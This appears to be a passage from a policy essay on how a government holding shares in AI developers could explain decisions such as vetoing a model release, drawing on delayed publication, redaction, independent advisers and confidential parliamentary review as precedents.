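Central banks have long experience of publishing sensitive information late. The US Federal Reserve announces its interest rate decisions at once, publishes minutes three weeks later, and releases full transcripts after about five years. It waits two years to name the banks that borrow from its emergency lending window, because customers might rush to withdraw their money if they learned of a loan immediately. These delays are fixed, so officials can't extend them when the contents turn out to be embarrassing.

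Delayed publication suits AI decisions fairly well. Developers replace their models within months, so most commercial secrets about a model would lose their value within a year, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer. A government could therefore set a fixed date for publishing commercial information and review dangerous findings separately. A delay reduces accountability, however, because the minister may have left office by the time anyone reads the reasons for a decision, and other shareholders would get those reasons too late to use them.

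A government can publish earlier if it redacts the dangerous parts. Since 2015, American law has required the government to review and, as far as possible, publish significant opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance in secret. If even a redacted version would reveal too much, the government can publish a summary instead. Lawyers and journalists can then at least debate how the court interprets the law.

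A ministry that redacts its own reasons may well remove too much, as the fully withheld records on the American AI framework suggest. A judge can examine such papers privately and order the release of more, but somebody has to sue first, and the process takes time. It would be better to write a confidential annex and a short public explanation from the start, because an explanation that makes sense without the secret facts is more useful than a long document with most of its words redacted.

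### Advisers and confidential review

An independent adviser could examine the evidence before the state decides, as the Council on Ethics did. Norway's guidelines of November 2025 show that an adviser's independence guarantees the public little. The Ministry of Finance kept the rule that the Council works "independently and autonomously" and requires it to publish its principles for choosing companies to investigate. But the Council's findings on companies stay private, and the ministry sets the Council's budget and can change the guidelines itself.

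In a companion paper, Kahan and Rock examined other ways to keep politicians at a distance, such as independent directors, special trusts, separate management companies and shares without votes. They concluded that none gave other shareholders robust protection. Their finding suggests that an adviser needs more than a separate office, although they weren't concerned with public safety, where some political control may be desirable. The adviser should have a legal right to publish its advice, or at least to announce that the government rejected it.

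A legislature can also review the secret material. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, sees classified papers and publishes reports with the sensitive parts removed. The prime minister can require removals after consulting the committee, but the report must include a statement that material was removed. The prime minister sees each report before Parliament does, which can cause delay. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but Parliament didn't receive it until July 2020, after a general election and a long wait for a new committee.

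In the United States, Congress can get confidential briefings on completed reviews by the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. A review of this kind produced the U.S. Steel golden share. Auditors could check AI decisions in a similar way, and would be better suited than legislators to comparing many votes and meetings with the state's policy.

Confidential review meets most of Bovens's conditions for accountability, because a specific body can question the minister and judge the decision, and the minister may face consequences. It doesn't fully provide public accountability, which Bovens and colleagues define partly as giving an account openly rather than "discreetly, behind closed doors". Citizens would have to trust the reviewers, so they should publish their verdict even when they can't publish the evidence.

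A state owner could combine these methods when it vetoes a model release. The minister would announce the veto within a day and send the full reasons to the legislative committee within a week. A public version would follow within 30 days, with a statement from the committee on whether it matched the confidential one. After a year, the government would have to publish the rest or persuade the committee that each withheld item was still dangerous to publish.
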